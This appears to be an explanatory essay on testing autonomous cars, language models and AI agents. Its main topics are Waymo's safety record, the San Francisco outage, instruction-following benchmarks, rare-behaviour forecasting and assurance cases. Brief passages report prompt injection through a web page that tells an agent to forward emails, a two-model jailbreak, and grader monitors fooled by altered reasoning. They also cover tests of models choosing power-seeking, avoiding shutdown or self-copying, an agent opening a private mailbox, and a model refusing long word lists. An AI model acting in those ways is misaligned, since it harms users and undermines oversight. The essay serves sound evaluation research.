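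Waymo's mileage is still too small for a conclusion about deaths. It is close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but that figure assumes no deaths. Waymo counts deaths together with serious injuries and says it hasn't driven enough to compare death rates separately. Even a record without deaths would be only borderline evidence, because human drivers with the national average death rate would have about a 5 per cent chance of achieving it.

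Waymo has also used simulation to study fatal crashes without waiting for them to happen. Its researchers reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82 per cent of them when it replaced the other driver. These results are useful evidence about how the software handles human mistakes, but they provide little evidence about mistakes that only a driverless car would make, since those don't appear in records of human crashes.

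The conditions of the 3/*N* rule limit the results in other ways. Waymo combines data from many software versions because the data for each version alone would be too small to analyse. It judges each new version by a separate safety review. The comparison also covers only surface streets in cities without appreciable snow, so it does not describe freeways or winter roads.

According to Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026), California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's cars from freeways in November 2026 after they repeatedly entered active construction zones. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026), which summarises the company's recall filings, lists eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. None caused a collision or an injury, so a count of crashes would have missed the problem even if it had included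 freeways.

A second recall concerned a combination of ordinary conditions. In May 2026, one of the police officers directing traffic by hand at an intersection signalled a Waymo car to stop. The car stopped, but passing traffic then briefly hid the officer. The car still had to obey the signal, but the intersection looked clear, so it moved forward and hit a vehicle that came out from behind an obstruction.

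### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars could cross intersections with dark traffic lights by treating them as four-way stops, but many stalled during the outage. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) confirmed that the company's procedure had worked in smaller outages but led to delays in this one.

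The cause was a shared queue of requests for remote help. When a car's software was uncertain about a dark signal, it could send a request for a remote employee to confirm that it was safe to go, and the car waited for a reply. In a later filing with California's Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) said that signals began to fail around noon but that its cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 p.m. the number of requests rose well above normal, and replies slowed. The company suspended its service at 5.55 p.m.

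A simple example shows why the delays came suddenly. Suppose ten employees can each answer two requests a minute. If fifteen requests arrive each minute, most cars get a quick answer. If twenty-five arrive, the queue grows by five a minute. After half an hour, 150 cars are waiting, and a new request takes seven and a half minutes to get an answer. The Voice of San Francisco reports that Waymo had about 70 remote assistants, but the company has not published how many requests they received or how quickly they could answer.

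Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of them spent some time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. The company points out that some of these stops had other causes, such as heavy traffic. More than 96 per cent ended when the car drove on by itself, and staff or emergency workers had to retrieve the rest. (SFCTA (2026), the county's transportation authority, gives the number of stalled cars as more than 1,500, which confuses stops with cars.)

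*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. One car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. A city employee spent 53 minutes on a call to Waymo's hotline for emergency services, mostly on hold. Waymo's crash statistics would include these events only if a collision also occurred. An operator can also easily undercount its own failures. Waymo knew of two cars that emergency workers had moved, while the city had records of at least four such incidents.

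Tests of single cars could not have revealed this problem, however many the company ran. Suppose its cars had crossed 7,000 dark signals during small outages without a long stop. By the 3/*N* rule, the chance of a long stop would be below about one in 2,300, so the company would expect no more than about three in the next 7,000 crossings. But this assumes that crossings are independent. During a large outage, every request lengthens the wait for the next car, and one stalled car can block several more. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted that some robotaxis were blocking others and warned against treating each car as independent.

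Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this appeared to be an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software, but the cars' rule of waiting for an answer also contributed. The failure required only two conditions, a dark signal and an overloaded queue, so the number of possible cases did not make it hard to find. Waymo could have simulated a large outage with its whole fleet and a realistic number of employees. It might also have learned from a warning in June 2025, when emergency dispatchers made five calls to the hotline, lasting 38 minutes in total, without an effective response.

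After the outage, Waymo added an alert for sudden increases in help requests about dark signals. It also built a way to mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there send fewer requests. The mark is another input, which increases the number of cases the design must handle, but it distinguishes an isolated broken signal from a citywide outage.

### When someone searches for a failure

A low failure rate protects much less against someone who is trying to make the system fail. Suppose a twenty-sensor washer fails in only one of its 1,048,576 cases, all equally common. A household doing one wash a day would meet that case about once in 2,900 years. Someone with a fast simulation of the machine could try every case in minutes, then cause the failure whenever they liked.

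An attacker may not need to try every case. A lock with twenty two-position switches has just over a million combinations, so a random guess has less than one chance in a million of opening it. But if each switch clicks when it is in the right position, a thief can set them one at a time and open the lock after testing at most twenty switches. Attacks on image classifiers use similar feedback. The attacker uses the program's scores to find small changes that bring it closer to a mistake.

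Haug and colleagues' count of cases matters more against an attacker than in ordinary use. If each case independently had a one-in-a-million chance of being faulty, a randomly chosen wash would have the same one-in-a-million chance of failing on a two-sensor machine as on a twenty-sensor one. But the chance that the machine has at least one faulty case for an attacker to find would be about 0.0004 per cent with two sensors and 65 per cent with twenty. Real faults are not independent, so these figures only illustrate the effect.

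Wiesbrock mentions a well-known picture of a panda that a network misclassified as a gibbon, and accepts that someone can probably always find such counterexamples. He concludes that a single failed test doesn't make an AI system defective and that a rate of one error in 10,000 may be satisfactory. This standard is reasonable for a camera that counts animals in a forest but poor for one that controls a locked door, because an intruder who finds one picture that works can use it repeatedly.

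Limiting the number of attempts restores some of the value of a low rate. A thief who gets three guesses at a four-digit bank code has a 3 in 10,000 chance of success if all codes are equally likely. The limit doesn't help if the attacker can practise on a copy. A proof that covers a whole region of inputs still helps in that case, because it holds for every input in the region, whoever chose it.

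### Giving the ODD probabilities

To estimate a realistic failure rate for ordinary use, a tester has to know how often each condition occurs. An operational design domain usually lists conditions such as rain, darkness and fog, but not their frequencies. Wiesbrock, of ITPower Solutions in Berlin, proposes adding the frequencies, and gives the example of an automatic train that must detect obstacles on the track.

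He starts with an ontology, a structured list of the things the train may meet, their properties and their relations to one another. He then assigns a probability to each combination of conditions. Testers can use these probabilities to draw a representative set of tests, decide how many they need for a given level of confidence, and check whether the training data contain conditions in realistic proportions. Stefani and colleagues' coverage rule, by contrast, does not depend on how often conditions occur.

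The main obstacle is again the product rule. A Bayesian network, a standard way to describe such probabilities, has a table for each condition showing how its likelihood depends on others. If visibility depends on ten conditions with five levels each, its table needs 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 rows. Wiesbrock asks the engineer only for the overall frequency of each level (50 frequencies for the ten conditions) and for formulas that describe how conditions influence one another. A program then calculates the full network.

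The formulas are essential because knowing how often each condition occurs does not determine how often they occur together. If it rains 20 per cent of the time and is dark 40 per cent of the time, it may be both dark and rainy from 0 to 20 per cent of the time. The figure is 8 per cent only if rain and darkness are independent. If a train fails to detect obstacles only when it is dark and rainy, its predicted failure rate depends on which figure is used.

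Such a model can also correct existing test results. The tester with 900 cats and 100 dogs can calculate the accuracy for each animal, then weight the results by the real proportions to get an overall accuracy of 90.7 per cent. This removes the bias, but the figure for dogs still rests on only 100 pictures, so it could easily be off by several percentage points.

Weighting is particularly useful for rare conditions. If a city-wide power cut affects one driving hour in 10,000, a representative sample of 3,000 hours has about a 74 per cent chance of containing no power cut. A tester can instead run many simulated power cuts and give the results a weight of one in 10,000 in the final estimate. The accuracy of that estimate depends on the weight, which for rare events may be little more than a guess.

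Mistakes about dependence between failures can make the probability assigned to an untested case badly wrong. Suppose a city has 1,000 traffic signals, each dark one-thousandth of the time. If the model treats them as independent, the chance that 300 are dark at once is less than one in 10⁶⁰⁰, and no tester would bother with that case. But a single substation fire can cause it. An engineer who thinks of this shared cause can add the power supply to the model and give such an outage a realistic probability.

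## Does the argument hold for language models and AI agents?

A language model cannot be tested exhaustively because each added token multiplies the number of possible prompts. Tokens are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each position in a prompt is an input with 100,000 levels, so there are 100,000¹⁰⁰⁰ = 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ prompts of 1,000 tokens. Most are gibberish, just as most of the images that Haug and colleagues counted are noise. In 1951 the mathematician Claude Shannon estimated that English carries about one bit of information per letter. At four letters to a token, that leaves about 2⁴⁰⁰⁰, or 10¹²⁰⁴, plausible English prompts of this length.

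An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a file search or an email account, so that it can act, look at the result and choose its next action. An agent that picks one of ten actions at each of fifty steps has 10⁵⁰ possible sequences of actions. Trying them all at a billion a second would take about 3 × 10³³ years. An eleventh action would multiply the number of sequences by about 117, because the agent could use it at any of the fifty steps. If each of the original ten actions could also have ten different results, there would be 10¹⁰⁰ possible sequences of actions and results.

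Running every prompt once would still not cover every case, because a language model usually picks its tokens partly at random and can answer the same prompt in different ways. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five small models trained to refuse them. When one of these models always took the most likely next token, it gave harmful answers to 1.6 per cent of the requests. When it answered each request 10,000 times with random sampling, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 per cent of the requests. An answer with a 1 in 10,000 chance of appearing on each attempt has about a 63 per cent chance of appearing at least once in 10,000 attempts. Each prompt therefore has a probability of failure, whereas each case in the washing-machine example either passes or fails.

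### The missing list of inputs

Instead of testing every case, engineers can use a covering array or require a test in every part of an operational design domain. Both methods still need a list of inputs and their levels. The designer of a washing machine can write that list on a single page, but nobody has a useful one for a language model.

Tokens are easy to list, but like pixels they make poor test inputs. Any two positions in a prompt can hold ten billion combinations of tokens, so covering every pair would take at least that many prompts, almost all of them nonsense. A tester would rather vary properties such as the subject, the language and the user's purpose, but there is no agreed list of these properties, and they have no clear levels. A small difference in wording can also reverse the correct response, as when "delete all files except the invoices" becomes "delete all files including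 the invoices".

In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) extracted 240 current testing practices from 26 documents, mostly American, British and NATO, and noted what each practice assumes about the system under test. They also interviewed about a dozen specialists. They identified eight assumptions and argue that agents weaken all of them.

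| Assumption | How agents weaken it |
|---|---|
| Behaviour falls into classes that testers can specify | An agent puts together its own course of action |
| Testers can specify the inputs in advance | An agent decides what to look up |
| Connections to other systems are fixed before deployment | An agent can gain tools and helpers later |
| Repeated trials come from a stable process | A small early difference can change every later step |
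| Results stay valid until someone declares a change | An agent's memory changes its behaviour without a new version |
| The objective stays the same | An agent reorders its priorities as events unfold |
| Tested components remain predictable once combined | Agents send each other text that they write as they go |
| A human supervisor can step in | An agent may act too fast or too obscurely for a person to follow |

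The first assumption allows a tester to try only one example from each class, as Kuhn and his co-authors did when they used eight times of day to represent a whole day. Richard and colleagues illustrate the difficulty of grouping cases this way with the example of an agent that recommends where to send military units. One recommendation moves a maintenance unit between two support areas. Another removes the unit screening the main force an hour before that force goes into action. Both reassign one unit, so a tester might put them in the same class and try only the first.

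The class also has to describe the agent's whole course of action, because an agent can get a good result despite taking a bad step. Suppose two agents book the correct flight, but one finds the traveller's passport number by opening a colleague's private mailbox. A test that checks only the booking passes both. Even if the tester records every step, someone has to decide which of the many possible ways to book the flight are acceptable.

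The assumption about inputs fails because an agent selects part of its own input while it works. In another of the scenarios, an agent maintains a picture of the ships around a naval task group and decides which radars and other sensors to consult. If it consults different sensors in different test conditions, a tester can't easily tell what caused a change in its performance. Similarly, if a washer read its cloudiness sensor only in hot rooms, a tester who compared hot rooms with cold ones would be changing both the temperature and the set of inputs.

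Text that an agent looks up can also contain instructions. A web page it opens to check a price might include an instruction to forward the user's emails, and the agent may follow it. Checking the page's format does not reveal the instruction, because it is ordinary text.

Fixed connections matter because they define what the tester has to examine. Richard and colleagues describe a coalition in which each country's agent reports to a shared one. When another country joins, its agent brings its own rules of engagement and chain of authority. The earlier tests covered only the earlier arrangement, so the new connections are untested. Agents can add connections more often than other systems because some designs let them add tools or create further agents as they work.

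Combining components can also produce failures that the components rarely show alone. Richard and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which an attacker obtained unsafe results 43 per cent of the time by using two models together, but less than 3 per cent of the time with either model alone. Testing loosely connected parts separately is therefore a less reliable remedy, at least when someone deliberately combines them to cause harm.

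A developer can restore some of the assumptions by removing features. Erasing an agent's memory after each task makes old test results more relevant, and a fixed list of tools keeps its connections from changing. But these restrictions make the agent less useful. A naval watch officer, for example, wants the system to remember what happened on the previous watch. Richard and colleagues inferred the weaknesses from descriptions of agents and testing methods rather than measuring them in trials. They also relied on public documents, so secret military programmes may already have answers to some of these problems.

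### Learning from a tiny share of the cases

The strongest reply to the 2022 paper is that nobody designs a language model case by case. Training adjusts the model until it does well on examples, and it then handles prompts that were not among them. This works because real inputs have structure. Sentences follow grammar, programs follow the rules of their language, and the same facts and patterns recur in many contexts.

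Haug and colleagues set this structure aside when they counted designs. They assumed a "total lack of knowledge" about the design except for its sensors and surroundings. Like the no free lunch theorems, their count has no bias towards any kind of rule. They acknowledge that expertise supplies such a bias in practice, and they credit Mitchell with recognising the need for it in 1980. Training also supplies bias, because it favours some rules over others that fit the examples equally well.

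The washer shows how much a bias can reduce the number of rules a learner must consider. Suppose it has twenty two-level sensors and must learn from example loads when to run a long wash. The designer knows only that the correct rule depends on three of the sensors and calls for a long wash when those three show one particular set of readings. There are 1,140 ways to choose the three sensors and eight possible sets of readings for each choice, so there are 9,120 possible rules.

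A rule that is wrong for more than 1 per cent of loads has less than a 0.99ᵐ chance of agreeing with *m* random examples. With *R* possible rules, the chance that any such bad rule survives is at most *R* × 0.99ᵐ. Setting this to 5 per cent gives

number of examples ≈ (ln *R* + 3) ÷ 0.01

With only one rule to check, ln *R* is zero and the formula becomes the 3/*N* rule. The number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of rules. The next table applies the formula to washers with more sensors.

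| Two-level sensors | Cases | Possible three-sensor rules | Examples that are enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | about 1 million | 9,120 | about 1,200 |
| 40 | about 1.1 trillion | 79,040 | about 1,400 |
| 10,000 | about 10³⁰¹⁰ | about 1.3 trillion | about 3,100 |

Going from 20 sensors to 10,000 adds about 3,000 digits to the number of cases but less than triples the number of examples a learner needs. That number depends on how many possible rules the learner has to tell apart, which in turn depends on how complicated the rule may be. Most of the 10,000 sensors are irrelevant to any one rule, and the learner can soon use the examples to eliminate them.

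If the correct rule for twenty sensors could be anything, there would be 2¹⁰⁴⁸⁵⁷⁶ possible rules. The formula then gives about 73 million examples, roughly 70 times the number of cases. Without any restriction on the rule, each example shows what to do in only one case, so the learner has to see every case. Haug and colleagues' argument is correct for a learner with no restriction on the rule, but engineers and trained networks don't learn under that condition.

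The formula poorly predicts how much data a real language model needs. A model with eight billion 16-bit adjustable numbers has about 2 to the power of 128 billion possible settings, for which the formula gives nearly nine trillion independent examples. Large networks often generalise from far fewer examples than the formula gives, and researchers do not fully understand why. Many settings produce nearly the same behaviour, and training tends to find some kinds of rule more readily than others. But a network can also memorise randomly assigned labels for pictures, so doing well on the training examples does not prove that it has found a general rule.

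Even where the formula applies, it guarantees a good average but little about any particular case. Suppose thick fabric is one of the three readings that call for a long wash. In one household, nearly all thick loads are heavy and nearly all thin ones are light, with exceptions in only 0.5 per cent of washes. A washer that goes by weight instead of thickness would be wrong in at most 0.5 per cent of washes, which is within the limit of 1 per cent. But it would be wrong for every heavy load of thin fabric in which the other two readings call for a long wash. The wolf classifier made the same kind of mistake by relying on snow.

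The guarantee also assumes that future loads resemble the examples. If the household starts taking in a hotel's sheets, which are thin and heavy, a rare kind of load becomes common. Users can likewise start giving a language model new kinds of work, especially when it gains new abilities.

### Many instructions at once

Prompts with many instructions test how well a model handles new combinations. In *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025) asked 20 models to write a business report that included up to 500 specified words. When given all 500, the best models included about 340 of them (68 per cent). Models also tended to favour earlier instructions.

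Newer models soon passed that limit. In May 2026, Arize, which sells tools for monitoring AI systems, published results from a new version of the test in *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions*. Newer models included all 500 words, so the company enlarged the vocabulary to 10,000. DeepSeek V4 Pro began to omit words at about 750 and missed nearly half of them at 2,000. Claude Opus 4.7 included about half of the words at 5,000. GPT-5.5 included 99 per cent of the words up to 5,000, apart from one dip. Gemini 3.1 Pro also did well up to 5,000, but beyond that it sometimes used its whole text allowance on reasoning and wrote little or no report.

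These results come from a vendor, have not been peer reviewed, and cover only instructions to include specific words. Including one word rarely prevents a model from including another, so these instructions are close to the independent inputs in Haug and colleagues' model.

The test also produced one failure that did depend on combinations. Claude Opus 4.7 refused some of the longer lists, apparently because certain words together set off a safety filter. A list of 500 words contains 124,750 pairs, and a list of 5,000 contains about 12.5 million, so a longer list is much more likely to include a pair that sets off the filter. Arize had to remove suspicious words and repeat many of the requests before it could measure how many words the model included.

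Instructions about the form of a text are harder to follow together. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) measured how often GPT-4o, a model from 2024, followed single instructions. It always added a title when asked, and it followed instructions on forbidden words 95 per cent of the time, bullet points 88 per cent, the number of paragraphs 87 per cent and the number of sentences 73 per cent. If the last four were independent, the model would follow all of them in about 53 per cent of its answers (0.95 × 0.88 × 0.87 × 0.73).

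Vasileva (2026) tested 15 models on such combinations in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*. Each prompt contained one to twelve instructions, drawn from 36 types. A typical prompt asked for a short essay on renewable energy with no letter "e", exactly three paragraphs, no word longer than eight letters, and the words "solar", "carbon" and "wind". A program, rather than another language model, checked every answer.

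With eight instructions, the models followed each one about 41 per cent of the time on average, but followed all eight in only 5.7 per cent of answers. GPT-5.5 did best, but its rate of complete success fell below half at seven instructions. For twelve of the 15 models, that rate fell below half at three or fewer. GPT-5.5 could include thousands of specified words in a report, so the number of instructions alone does not determine how hard a prompt is. The scoring also differs, since a report with 99 per cent of 5,000 specified words still lacks 50 of them and would fail a test that required them all.

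Vasileva then looked for pairs of instructions that interfere with each other. Across 601 pairs, the average correlation between failures was only 0.067, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means that two instructions always fail together. Most of this correlation came from shared features of the text. For example, a response with the wrong number of sentences violates every instruction that depends on the count. The collapse therefore came mainly from separate failures accumulating, as in Dijkstra's formula for a program with many components, although each instruction also became somewhat harder to follow as the prompt grew.

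Raising the average rate of 41 per cent to the eighth power gives 0.08 per cent, far below the observed 5.7 per cent, partly because the models differ so much. If one model follows each instruction 80 per cent of the time and another 30 per cent, they follow all eight about 17 per cent and 0.007 per cent of the time, for an average of about 8 per cent. Raising their average rate of 55 per cent to the eighth power would give less than 1 per cent. Some models' failures were also more strongly correlated than others'.

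There are more than 30 million ways to choose eight of the 36 types of instruction, and about 1.25 billion ways to choose twelve, although most sets of twelve contain contradictory instructions. Vasileva used 4,527 prompts. A formula fitted to the results for one to eight instructions predicted the average success per instruction for nine to twelve with an error of only 0.2 percentage points. As with the combined disturbances to images, the formula predicts average performance, not which answers will fail. Asking the models to plan first made no difference, and giving them five attempts let them handle only one or two more instructions before their success collapsed.

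### Forecasting rare behaviour from near misses

A failure that never appears in a small test can still appear after release, when the model answers far more queries. If 900 test queries produce no failure, the 3/*N* rule puts the failure rate below about one in 300, which would still allow 300 failures in 90,000 queries. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to improve on this rule by measuring how close each test query came to causing a failure.

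The researchers began with the probability that a query produces the unwanted behaviour. One harmless answer doesn't show whether this probability is one in a hundred or one in a billion, but testers can estimate it from many answers to the same query. If the unwanted behaviour is producing a specific sentence, they can calculate its probability directly from the probabilities the model assigns to each token. The researchers then looked at how the highest probability among the queries grows as the number of queries increases.

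In an invented example, a developer has 1,000 test queries. The riskiest 1 per cent each have at least a 1 in 100 million chance of producing the behaviour, and the riskiest 0.1 per cent have at least a 1 in 10,000 chance. These are the chances to expect for the worst query among 100 and among 1,000, respectively.

| Number of queries | Chance of the behaviour for the riskiest query | Source |
|---|---|---|
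| 100 | 1 in 100,000,000 | Test |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Test |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10 | Forecast |

The number of zeros halves with each tenfold increase in queries, from eight to four to two to one. More generally, the method assumes that the logarithm of the highest probability shrinks by a constant factor with each tenfold increase. Extreme value theory gives some reason to expect this pattern. The developer estimates the factor from the ten riskiest test queries and uses it to extrapolate to larger numbers of queries.

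The main experiments used Claude models from 2024 and machine-written requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. The researchers generated 100,000 queries for each substance, made forecasts from a few hundred of them and checked the forecasts against the rest. When they used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000, 86 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, but the average error across all settings for the riskiest query was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50.

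Jones and colleagues compared their method with one that fits a bell-shaped curve to all the test queries. That curve mostly reflects ordinary queries, which reveal little about the most dangerous ones. The bell-curve method underestimated the risk 72 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the new method. For safety, underestimating the risk is usually worse than overestimating it, because it may lead a developer to release a model too early.

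In a second set of experiments, the model answered multiple-choice questions about whether to seek power, avoid being switched off or copy itself elsewhere. The researchers varied the background instructions, for example by setting the model to work in sales or medicine. The forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for forecasts based on the bell-shaped curve. But a model's answers on a questionnaire may differ from what an agent does with real tools.

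Small chances add up over many queries, so the total risk can be high even if no single query is especially risky. Jones and colleagues therefore also forecast the combined risk, and their method was again more accurate than the bell-shaped curve.

The forecasts extended to at most 1,000 times the size of the test set, while popular models answer billions of queries. Because each forecast rests on only ten queries, a different test set can give a different result. The method also requires test queries that resemble those in real use, but people who want harmful answers will change their requests when the first ones fail. The researchers did not study how much this would affect the forecasts. A developer must also decide in advance which behaviour to look for, so the method can show that a known failure is likely but cannot reveal one that nobody has thought of.

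Angell and colleagues used a method that estimates the probability of a rare harmful answer using ten to twenty times fewer samples. They also found that harmless rewording can change this probability by several orders of magnitude, so a good result for one version of a request is weak evidence about the next. Estimates for a whole collection of queries were more useful, and predicted both the average and the worst risk among queries outside the collection.

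### The claims that testing can support

Organisations that deploy agents must decide what to do with incomplete evidence. In June 2026 the US Department of War launched Agent Network, a system of agents that search military data and present commanders with options. The department promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight". Richard and colleagues recommend setting out the basis for such a promise in an assurance case, often called a safety case when it concerns safety.

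An assurance case has three parts: claims about the system, evidence for them, and an argument for why the evidence supports the claims. Richard and colleagues consider the argument the weak point for agents, because the agent in use may differ from the one tested. Misconfigured evaluations in 2026 also put some agents in conditions their testers had not intended, so an assurance case has to establish what an agent could reach during a test.

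The documents the reviewers examined don't support a broad claim such as "this agent will behave safely". The reviewers think developers can still support narrower claims if the methods behind those claims mature.

| Narrower claim | Possible evidence | Remaining difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The agent is fit for one stated role in stated conditions | Tests spread across those conditions | An opponent may create other conditions |
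| Testers can recognise a bad course of action behind a good result | Records of every step | Someone has to judge the steps |
| The agent cannot break certain rules | Software that checks each action first | The rules must be precise |
| The agent's results vary by no more than a stated amount | Repeated runs from the same starting point | Its memory may change later |

The number of prompts matters least to the claim about rules. Suppose an agent handles complaints for a shop and may refund up to £50 without approval. If every payment has to pass through software that rejects larger amounts, no prompt can make the agent issue a single refund of £60. The developer needs to verify only that the software works and that no payment can bypass it. The lock that keeps a washer's door closed works the same way.

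The rule can still allow what the shop wanted to prevent. A customer might persuade the agent to pay £500 in ten refunds of £50, each within the limit. A second rule could limit the total for each customer, but it would need a record of earlier refunds as another input.

Judging whole courses of action is harder to automate. Developers often use another language model to read and grade an agent's record, since people can't read millions of steps. In one experiment that Richard and colleagues cite, changing the agent's written reasoning but not its actions raised the grading models' false positive rate by up to 90 per cent. Richard and colleagues advise using such models to find records worth a closer look, not to certify a system.

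To measure variation, testers run the agent repeatedly with the same model, tools and starting memory. If it succeeds in 80 of 100 runs, its true success rate on that task is probably between about 71 and 87 per cent. This applies the sampling method to a single starting point. Developers can use the result as a baseline, and a later fall to 60 per cent is unlikely to be due to chance.

An agent's memory and connections can change in use, so some of the evidence has to come after release. Richard and colleagues suggest keeping an unchanged copy of the approved agent and giving both versions a sample of the same new tasks. A growing difference between their answers would show that the working agent has drifted. They also propose that test results have an expiry condition and that a named person or body take responsibility for the remaining uncertainty. American medical regulators already let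 manufacturers get advance approval for a limited range of changes to a device, which the researchers see as one possible model for agents.

An agent's owner then has to keep renewing the approval to use it. When to do so remains a matter of judgement, because researchers have not established how much an agent's behaviour may change before the owner should test it again, restore an earlier version or withdraw it.
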